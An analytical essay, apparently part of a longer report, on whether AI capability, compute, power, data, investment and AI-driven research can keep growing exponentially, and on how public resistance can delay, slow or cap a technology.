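All this progress may be on unrepresentative tasks. Benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because software has to mark them, and Naam's comparison with staff tasks at OpenAI and Google suggests that AI does much worse on real work. Naam estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (so about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

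These ratios are larger than the 33 and 41 that Naam found when comparing the same models, because they compare each company's figure with the best model from any company on that date. The rise from 33 to 133 comes from this change in comparison, so it does not show that the gap widened.

OpenAI published its data in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours on real research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Success evidently depends a great deal on the type of work, which a single horizon does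 not show.

In September, in an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The two reports are compatible, since a system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. But the September description would give a reader a much more favourable impression.

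### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an estimate made by converting scores on the index into METR's hours, well beyond the range in which METR's older tasks were reliable. An error in that conversion would change every ratio.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. As Naam complains, Anthropic has published too little data to settle this, but its lead would have to be 33-fold. That is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the recent pace, yet the companies' public models score similarly on Epoch AI's index.

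The objection that some real tasks are impossible is stronger. An employee may ask for a result that the data can't support, or give instructions that nobody could follow. Suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. A model must then succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. The model in the earlier example has an 80% horizon of half an hour on possible tasks, but its measured 80% horizon would fall to about seven and a half minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall by only about 30%. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no model, however capable, could have an 80% horizon.

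However, a constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without slowing its growth, so it can't explain the slow progress from June to October. A change in the tasks might explain it. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, and if tasks of the same length became harder, the horizon would understate the agents' improvement. Four months is also a short period, in which the horizon would have only slightly more than doubled on METR's trend.

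Naam's evidence is therefore stronger on how capable AI is at real work than on how fast that capability is growing. If capability on real work stayed 33-fold below capability on tests, it would follow the same exponential about 18 months later. It would be levelling off only if the gap kept widening fast enough to cancel the gains on tests, and the published data do not yet cover enough time to show that.

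### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks that computers cannot mark reliably. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reported these results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work.

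Models can be weak at a task and still be improving at it. METR rated the designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is an improvement, but two grades a year apart are too few to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR earlier found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels, but those tasks still had answers that somebody could check.

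Researchers have measured accelerating AI progress in software, mathematics and some machine-learning work with checkable results. For judgement and ordinary office work, they have evidence that AI is less capable but has improved somewhat, and no data series long enough to fit any curve.

### Where measurement runs out

Even in software, the length of a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty changes with length, using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. A model therefore needed much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes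 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their revised horizons predicted success better than METR's method on tasks left out of the fitting, mostly because of better estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The overall growth remained, and when they rescaled their estimates of each model's underlying ability, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

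The relation could also change for longer tasks. If tasks of several weeks were much harder for AI than the present line implies, the horizon would flatten even while ability kept rising at the same pace. If they were barely harder than tasks of several days, the horizon would rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. An unbounded scale isn't forced to flatten as a percentage score is, but it can still bend for reasons unrelated to the models' progress.

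Longer tasks also take more skilled work to calibrate. Four attempts at a 40-hour task require 160 hours, and a hundred such tasks would require 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's time. METR excludes long jobs that consist of many short ones, because a thousand separate one-hour problems are no harder than one. A long task qualifies only if each step depends on earlier ones.

METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough for the best models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and in February METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. Because the best models now fail few of the tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues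 added much longer tasks, but its title still says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. That is a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. With that much uncertainty, a single model's result could not show whether growth had slowed in the previous few months.

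## Whether AI's inputs and its effect on the economy can keep compounding

AI has improved so fast partly because companies have multiplied the resources they put into it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar spent on chips buys has grown about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which is enough to explain the whole increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of it.

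### Compute and chips

Part of that money has paid for longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The limit exists because chips and methods keep improving. Suppose that a company has a fixed budget and must finish a model by a fixed date. If it starts d years before the deadline, it can compute for d years, but with chips and methods that are d years out of date. If these improve at a combined rate g, the useful work done is proportional to

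d·e^(−g·d)

This is greatest when d = 1/g. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Chips also improve 1.49-fold a year, so g is about 1.5 and the best length for a run is eight months, close to Epoch AI's figure. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

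The supply of chips sets another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can outgrow the chip supply only while the leading developers take a rising share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in existence by about the middle of 2029. Google, Meta and xAI want chips too, so the two companies' share may stop rising sooner. By the spring of 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start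 of the year, which was some sign that chips were already scarce.

Larger data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI warned that this would slow the growth of compute, citing Meta's Hyperion site, which was then expected in late 2029 or 2030. According to Epoch's newer data, Hyperion is expected to reach more than twice the capacity of today's largest AI data centre by January 2028. A gigawatt site now takes about two years to build, so construction time seems less of an obstacle than it did.

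### Electric power

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Chips also do about 40% more computing with the same energy each year, so the largest site's computing power can grow about 3.2-fold a year.

OpenAI's total capacity has grown even faster, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. If it kept tripling, by the end of 2030 OpenAI alone would draw about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the whole United States today. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which is already slower than tripling.

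Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. Running around the clock, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than all American homes use now. The nearest limit is how quickly developers can get generators, grid connections and permits.

Published estimates don't predict that electricity supply will stop the trend before 2030. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training: power, chip manufacturing, data and delays from chips waiting for one another. It concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It was assessing whether this growth is technically feasible, not whether anyone will pay for it.

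### Data

DeepMind researchers published a rule in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that year that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A training set that started at the size of Llama 3's and grew 2.2-fold a year would reach 300 trillion tokens around the beginning of 2028.

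*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training text will run short at about the time growth in compute slows. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress that would have taken six years at the old pace would take 20 to 25. The compute forecast is reasonable if spending stops rising, because better chips alone would then increase compute 1.49-fold a year, a quarter of the present rate on a logarithmic scale.

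The argument that a shortage of text will slow AI is weaker. Developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, have models write more of it, or turn to reinforcement learning, which uses problems instead of documents. But reinforcement learning suits tasks with checkable answers, so a shortage of text might hold back judgement and general knowledge more than programming.

### Capital and revenue

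Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the 2026 total at over $800 billion, which for the first time exceeds the cash their businesses generate. By this estimate, the companies have already passed the nearest limit on capital, which is their own cash. They now rely more on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, so further growth in investment depends on what outside investors expect AI to earn.

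Revenue has so far given investors reason for optimism. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion.

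The planned data centres will need far more revenue than this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. To cover its running costs and recover the up-front cost in five years, the data centre must bring in about $8.5 billion a year. For 183 gigawatts, the figure is nearly $1.6 trillion a year, about 35 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. This rough calculation overstates the required revenue by assuming that buildings wear out as fast as chips, and understates it by ignoring interest.

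### How long can an input grow fourfold a year?

World spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Suppose that compute grows by a factor a each year, that a dollar buys b times as much compute each year, and that world output grows by a factor w. The time until spending rises from a share s of world output to a larger share S is

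years = ln(S/s)/ln(a/(b·w))

The table starts from 1% at the end of 2026 and assumes that world output grows 3% a year.

| Share of world output | Fourfold growth, chips don't improve | Fourfold growth, chips improve 1.49-fold | 2.5-fold growth, chips improve 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
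| 25% | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 100% | 3.4 years | 4.8 years | 9.4 years |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to power stations. Even with better chips, fourfold growth would absorb all of that investment by the spring of 2030. For comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh projects a buildout averaging 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took.

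According to Epoch AI's article, fourfold growth could continue only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. But by the same formula, even if world output suddenly began to grow 30% a year, AI spending would take only about nine months longer to reach 10% of it.

So the present growth in compute will very probably slow by the early 2030s, and the fastest version of it by about 2029. Even if spending then stayed level, companies would keep adding chips, and each generation would be better than the last.

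### Better algorithms and falling prices

Compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithms are improving threefold, so their product, which researchers call "effective compute", grows 15-fold a year. If spending froze and only chips and algorithms improved, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, a little over half the present pace on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons kept pace with effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about six and a half. The actual slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

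Customers see the gains in efficiency as lower prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their comparison, it fell four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

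Estimates of this kind vary widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. The rate also depends on how long ago AI first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold two years later, which is close to the 4.5-fold that better chips and algorithms would explain. The rapid early fall may come largely from competition, as companies can no longer charge extra for something that only they could do. Some of it may also be subsidy, since AI companies have sold services at a loss.

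Lower prices bring in customers who would not have paid the old price, as the threshold model of adoption predicts, but they don't guarantee more revenue. If the price falls 13-fold, customers must buy 13 times as much for revenue to stay level. AI companies have avoided a fall in revenue so far by continually releasing more capable models, for which people will still pay a high price. If capability stopped improving, falling prices could shrink the revenue that pays for compute.

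### The equation behind the research loop

AI could make up for slower growth in compute if it speeds up research on AI itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Economists commonly write the proportional growth of A as

A′/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. λ is usually less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

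If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

A′/A = c·A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so that each improvement in AI adds more research output than the increased difficulty takes away. If the first doubling of A takes a year and λ exceeds β by 0.2, each further doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and A would become infinite after 7.7 years. That is impossible, so some other limit, such as compute, must slow growth first. If β instead exceeds λ by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half years. The growth rate then keeps falling, but A never approaches a ceiling, so this isn't a logistic curve either.

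Bloom and colleagues, who counted the researchers behind Moore's law, also measured how fast ideas get harder to find across the American economy. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grew more slowly than before. Productivity growth per unit of research effort had fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

The paper's results differ widely between fields, although people often cite it as evidence that a research loop must fizzle out. If λ is 1, its estimate of β is 3.1 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for computer chips. So a doubling of the economy's productivity made the next doubling more than eight times as hard, while a doubling of chip density made the next one about 15% harder. If denser chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip research, chip progress would have accelerated.

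Nobody knows the ratio λ/β well for AI software. In 2025, Davidson and a colleague at Forethought, a research organisation, estimated it at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That range includes values well below and well above the threshold of 1.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other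 developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Models were not yet making major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training then.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic's redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to estimate λ and β. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. The public evidence is compatible with both hardly any acceleration and nearly a tripling. It also concerns well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider usefulness uncertain.

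In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. The speedup was also larger than some informed observers had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

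Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the research labour. The estimate supposes that training compute and better methods each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these count equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise ninefold. Cotra then raises the figure slightly to allow for the ideas that researchers have already used up. As ideas get harder to find, labour must also keep growing faster than it used to just to hold progress at the new pace.

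Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speedup AI caused. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. A company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute for the tests, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use separate compute. But Tadepalli's case relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published how much compute its experiments use.

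Whether growth can compound depends partly on what caused the speedup. If AI labour caused most of it, better models could bring further acceleration even with a fixed stock of chips. If compute for experiments caused much of it, the research loop will slow when companies can no longer multiply their spending. METR's result doesn't yet show whether the loop sustains itself, because a large one-time gain would also double the pace for a year.

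### Why capability may not become output

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses coding to show how slow steps can limit the gain from speeding up others. If coding is half of a researcher's work, and every project needs both coding and the other work, then improvements in coding can at most double the researcher's output.

The same arithmetic applies to an economy. Suppose every product requires two tasks, and workers at first spend half their time on each. AI speeds up one task but not the other, and workers move to wherever they are needed. In the last column, people can instead partly replace the slow task with more of the fast one, so output grows with the square root of the speedup.

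| Speedup of the first task | Output, both tasks essential | Share of work time on the slow task | Output, tasks partly replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 99.9% | 32 |

If AI became ten times faster at the first task every year, output in the second column would rise 82% in the first year, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. AI's capability would still be growing exponentially, but output would level off like an S-curve near its ceiling.

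The third column shows an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay must keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive, so live music gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As goods get cheaper, a growing share of work and spending goes to industries that have not improved, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of its slowest essential parts. Farming, for example, became much more productive and now makes up about 1% of American GDP.

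Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to AI in 2017. They showed that an economy can automate more and more tasks and still grow at a steady rate, because essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back the rest. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. For example, a drug company whose AI designs a hundred times as many molecules still has to wait for clinical trials.

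People can often work around the slow task, and the more easily they can, the looser this limit is. For example, a bank that automates its paperwork may redesign its loans so that fewer of them need a meeting. An economy probably behaves more like the second column of the table over a few years, and more like the last column over decades.

### The case for explosive growth

Some economists and AI researchers think AI could make the economy grow faster than it ever has. Davidson reviewed the arguments in a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed them in 2023. They use "explosive growth" to mean growth of around 30% a year, about ten times the recent world average.

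Their main argument starts from a standard equation in which output, Y, depends on machines and buildings, K, and on labour, L:

Y = T·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

K is capital, L is labor and T is the level of technology. If firms double K while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, so investment alone cannot keep growth going. Firms can't manufacture workers, but if AI systems and robots could do everything workers do, firms could build more L as well as more K, and doubling both would double output. The extra output would pay for more machines and more AI workers. Some of those AI workers would do research that raises T, so growth would accelerate.

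Davidson points out that a similar loop ran for most of history. A larger population had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and world growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke in the past century and a half, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because companies would build more of them as incomes rose.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and the difficulty of automating every task. They judged such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

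The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually be able to do every essential task. If AI performs a share x of all work at almost no cost and the rest is essential, output can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − x). That is twofold if AI does half of the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The weak-link argument therefore allows for very large gains. A tenfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 12% a year, several times the recent rate, before it slowed. The argument for explosive growth depends on AI doing the last few per cent as well, including physical work, and its progress on programming and mathematics tests is weak evidence that it can.

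### AI in the GDP figures

So far, AI has had a small effect on measured output, mostly through the building of data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that US spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend. It uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that GDP was only about 0.3% higher as a result.

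Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imported goods, mostly computers, which add to output in the countries that make them. The remaining quarter of 1.3% is about 0.3%. The boom in AI companies' shares also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%. These are increases in the level of GDP over about two years, so the effect on yearly growth is smaller.

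Higher interest rates offset some of the gain. Because the economy is already near full employment, the central bank in the model raises rates, which reduces housing and other investment. Actual private investment outside data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

None of this measures what AI does for the people who use it. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and describes signs of improvement in it as "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects on productivity, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect larger effects in coming years, as firms learn to use AI.

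Both the weak-link argument and the history of electric motors suggest that AI's effect would start slowly, so a slow start is poor evidence about its eventual size. It matters more for investment over the next few years, because funding for data centres depends on investors' belief in future earnings. In Furman's model, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 if spending on data centres levelled off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, which it should reach by the end of 2026. If the boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

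## How public resistance slows, caps or reverses a technology

Opponents of a technology can delay it, slow its growth, lower its ceiling or make it decline. A delay moves the curve to a later date without changing its shape. Slower growth means a lower early growth rate, k, so each doubling takes longer. A lower ceiling, L, stops growth at a level the technology would otherwise have passed, and a decline reduces the level already reached. Resistance has had all these effects. *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology* (Bauer, 1995) lists projects that opponents prevented, postponed, or forced their owners to abandon temporarily or permanently.

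When something grows quickly, these outcomes soon differ widely. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months, roughly as fast as AI time horizons have grown recently.

| Years | No resistance | One-year pause at the start | Growth rate halved | Ceiling of 10 | Halves every year after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 8.8 | 4 |
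| 3 | 512 | 64 | 23 | 9.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 181 | 10 | 0.5 |

The one-year pause leaves the quantity eight times lower at every later date, though the quantity still reaches each level only a year late. Halving the growth rate reduces the quantity by less than the pause does for the first two years. After three years, however, the quantity is about 23 times lower than it would have been, and a level that would have taken three years to reach takes six. The gap keeps widening for as long as the slower growth lasts.

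A pause can also delay progress by less than its own length. If developers stop training new models for a year while chips and methods keep improving, the first model after the pause will recover some of the lost progress. If half of normal progress (on a logarithmic scale) continued during the pause, the lasting delay would be six months.

Resistance in one country can also push activity into others. Suppose a country with 30% of the world's data centres bans them, and 90% of the work moves abroad. Activity in that country collapses, but the world total falls by only 3%. Bauer expected something similar in biotechnology, where companies could respond to local opposition or strict safety rules by building their laboratories in other countries. A local ban is therefore poor evidence of a world ceiling unless the activity cannot move elsewhere.

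### A model in which resistance lowers the ceiling

Resistance often grows with the technology, because more people live near it, compete with it or hear of accidents. A simple way to represent this is to subtract a term from the logistic equation:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L) − b·y²

Here b is the strength of the opposition and y is the total installations or users. Each one faces a yearly chance b·y of being blocked or shut down, which rises with the total, so the yearly loss is b·y·y. The model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real technology.

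Taking k·y outside the brackets turns the equation back into an ordinary logistic curve:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L*), where L* = kL/(k + bL)

If k, L and b all equal 1, the ceiling falls from 1 to one half. The early growth rate is still k, so early data contain almost no sign of the opposition to come. Researchers can't tell backlash from saturation using later data either, because a technology with no opponents and a technical ceiling of one half would follow exactly the same curve.

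The two still differ in what would raise the ceiling. If k and b both equal 1, raising the technical ceiling a hundredfold, from 1 to 100, would raise the actual ceiling only from 0.50 to 0.99, because the actual ceiling can never exceed k/b. Halving the strength of the opposition while the technical ceiling stayed at 1 would raise the actual ceiling from 0.50 to 0.67, about a third of that gain.

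To tell whether public resistance or saturation has flattened a growth curve, an analyst needs other evidence, such as refused permits, cancelled projects and prices. Customers wait and prices tend to rise when permits hold back supply, whereas sellers in a full market cut prices to attract the few customers left. Prices don't distinguish the two if the resistance comes from customers, because a boycott also leaves sellers with unsold goods.

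Some resistance, such as a tax or a religious objection, is there from the beginning. If it removes a constant share c of the total y each year, the early growth rate falls to k − c and the ceiling falls to L·(1 − c/k). Forecasters who measure growth early would already have counted at least part of this resistance.

People may also react to how fast a technology spreads. Mellor, Mobilia and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion*, extended the Bass model of adoption to include "Luddites", who permanently reject an innovation. In their model, receptive people win over those who have not heard of the innovation, then adopt it themselves. The faster they adopt it, the more of the uninformed turn against it. Innovations that are adopted slowly therefore spread widely, while those adopted quickly reach far fewer people.

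In the paper's model, faster adoption leads to lower final adoption, mainly because people stop spreading the word once they adopt, and quick adopters persuade hardly anybody first. Real users of a new product usually keep talking about it. Opponents, whom the paper calls Luddites, are not the main cause, so the result is a weaker warning for AI. In one example, a fifth of the population is receptive at the start. Solving the equations gives final adoption of 81% when the adoption rate, γ, is 0.3 and 44% when γ is 1. Without the Luddites, the figures are 97% and 53%, so fast adoption still stops at about half.

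### When resistance comes late

Harm can take years to become visible, and campaigns, lawsuits and legislation take more years. If opponents respond to the level of deployment D years ago, the illustrative model becomes

y′(t) = k·y(t)·(1 − y(t)/L) − b·y(t)·y(t − D)

Suppose again that k, L and b equal 1, with a starting level of 0.01. With no lag, the level rises smoothly to 0.5 and stays there. With a lag of five years, it passes 0.5 almost unopposed and peaks at about 0.89 after seven and a half years. By then opponents are reacting to the years of fastest growth, so the level falls to about 0.26 over the next seven years. It recovers as the opposition fades, then settles toward 0.5 in smaller and smaller swings.

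The overshoot depends on the lag multiplied by the growth rate. For a quantity that doubles every four months, a lag of about two and a half years has the same effect as the five-year lag in this example. Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after first commercial use for nuclear power, 12 to 15 years for information technology and 8 to 10 years for biotechnology. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but even the shortest lag is long compared with the pace of AI.

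For public resistance to reduce a technology's use, opponents must also be able to remove what already exists. If they can only block new construction, use levels off until the old equipment wears out. This is one reason existing data centres are harder to oppose than planned ones.

### The channels

Bans and moratoriums are the most direct form of resistance, though neither makes existing AI models less capable. A moratorium with a fixed end date is formally only a delay, but it can also limit how far AI eventually grows if investors expect legislators to renew it and take their money elsewhere.

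Licensing can delay a technology or slow its growth, depending on whether developers may start the next model while they wait for approval. Suppose each generation of a model takes four months to develop, is twice as capable as the last, and then takes regulators four months to review. If developers can work on the next generation during the review, the public gets every model four months late. If they must wait for approval before starting, capability doubles every eight months instead of every four, which halves the growth rate.

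Producers have used licensing against their competitors for centuries. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, describes craft guilds that fixed prices, prescribed methods and limited who could enter a trade. In 1772 a printers' guild legally stopped one of its own members from building a better press. Such rules did not always hold. In 1855 Vienna's cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, the inventor of a new process for making bentwood furniture, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The court protected his workshop by giving it an imperial privilege.

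Liability makes a technology more expensive to use, because a firm must allow for the damages it might have to pay. In the earlier example, half of firms buy a software tool that costs $1,000 a year. If expected lawsuit costs add another $1,000, only 16% do. Clear liability rules can increase adoption where firms are holding back because they don't know who would pay for a mistake.

Workers can strike, refuse to operate new machines or demand a share of the savings. Mokyr cites research on Indian cotton mills between the world wars, where workers blocked the use of larger spindles. Bombay, whose unions were especially militant, lost much of its market to other areas, so resistance there partly shifted production elsewhere. Unions may also oppose a technology they expect to accept eventually, to get better terms. That raises its cost and slows its spread without stopping it.

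Consumers can refuse to buy a product, but they cannot stop others from buying it. As Mokyr points out, a market has no way to record a "no" vote. Somebody who dislikes a product counts the same as somebody who has never thought about it. This pushes people towards politics if they object to a technology's effects on others.

Finally, opposition can raise borrowing costs, because lenders charge more when a council or court might stop a project. Repaying the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre in equal instalments over five years takes $9.5 billion a year at 8% interest and $11.3 billion at 15%, or 19% more. For a power station with a 30-year loan, the same rise in interest increases the payments by 71%. Political risk therefore raises costs more for long-lived assets such as power stations than for chips that must pay for themselves within a few years. Each year that delays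 keep a finished $38 billion site idle also costs about $3 billion in interest at 8%.

### Who organises, and who decides

The American economist Mancur Olson offered the best-known explanation of how a minority can block a change that benefits most people. Suppose a new machine saves 100 million consumers $2 a year each and costs 1,000 workers $50,000 a year each. Consumers gain $200 million a year in total, and workers lose $50 million. But no consumer will spend an afternoon campaigning for $2, while every worker has good reason to attend meetings, pay a lobbyist and vote on this issue alone. A small group can also more easily notice members who leave the work to others.

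Olson later extended the argument to whole countries. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) summarizes his view that stable societies accumulate such groups over time, which slows the adoption of new technology and so reduces economic growth. However, a group's size changes its incentives. Mokyr notes that unions in Sweden and Germany after 1945 joined coalitions to raise productivity. They represented so many workers that their members bore the cost but also received much of the benefit.

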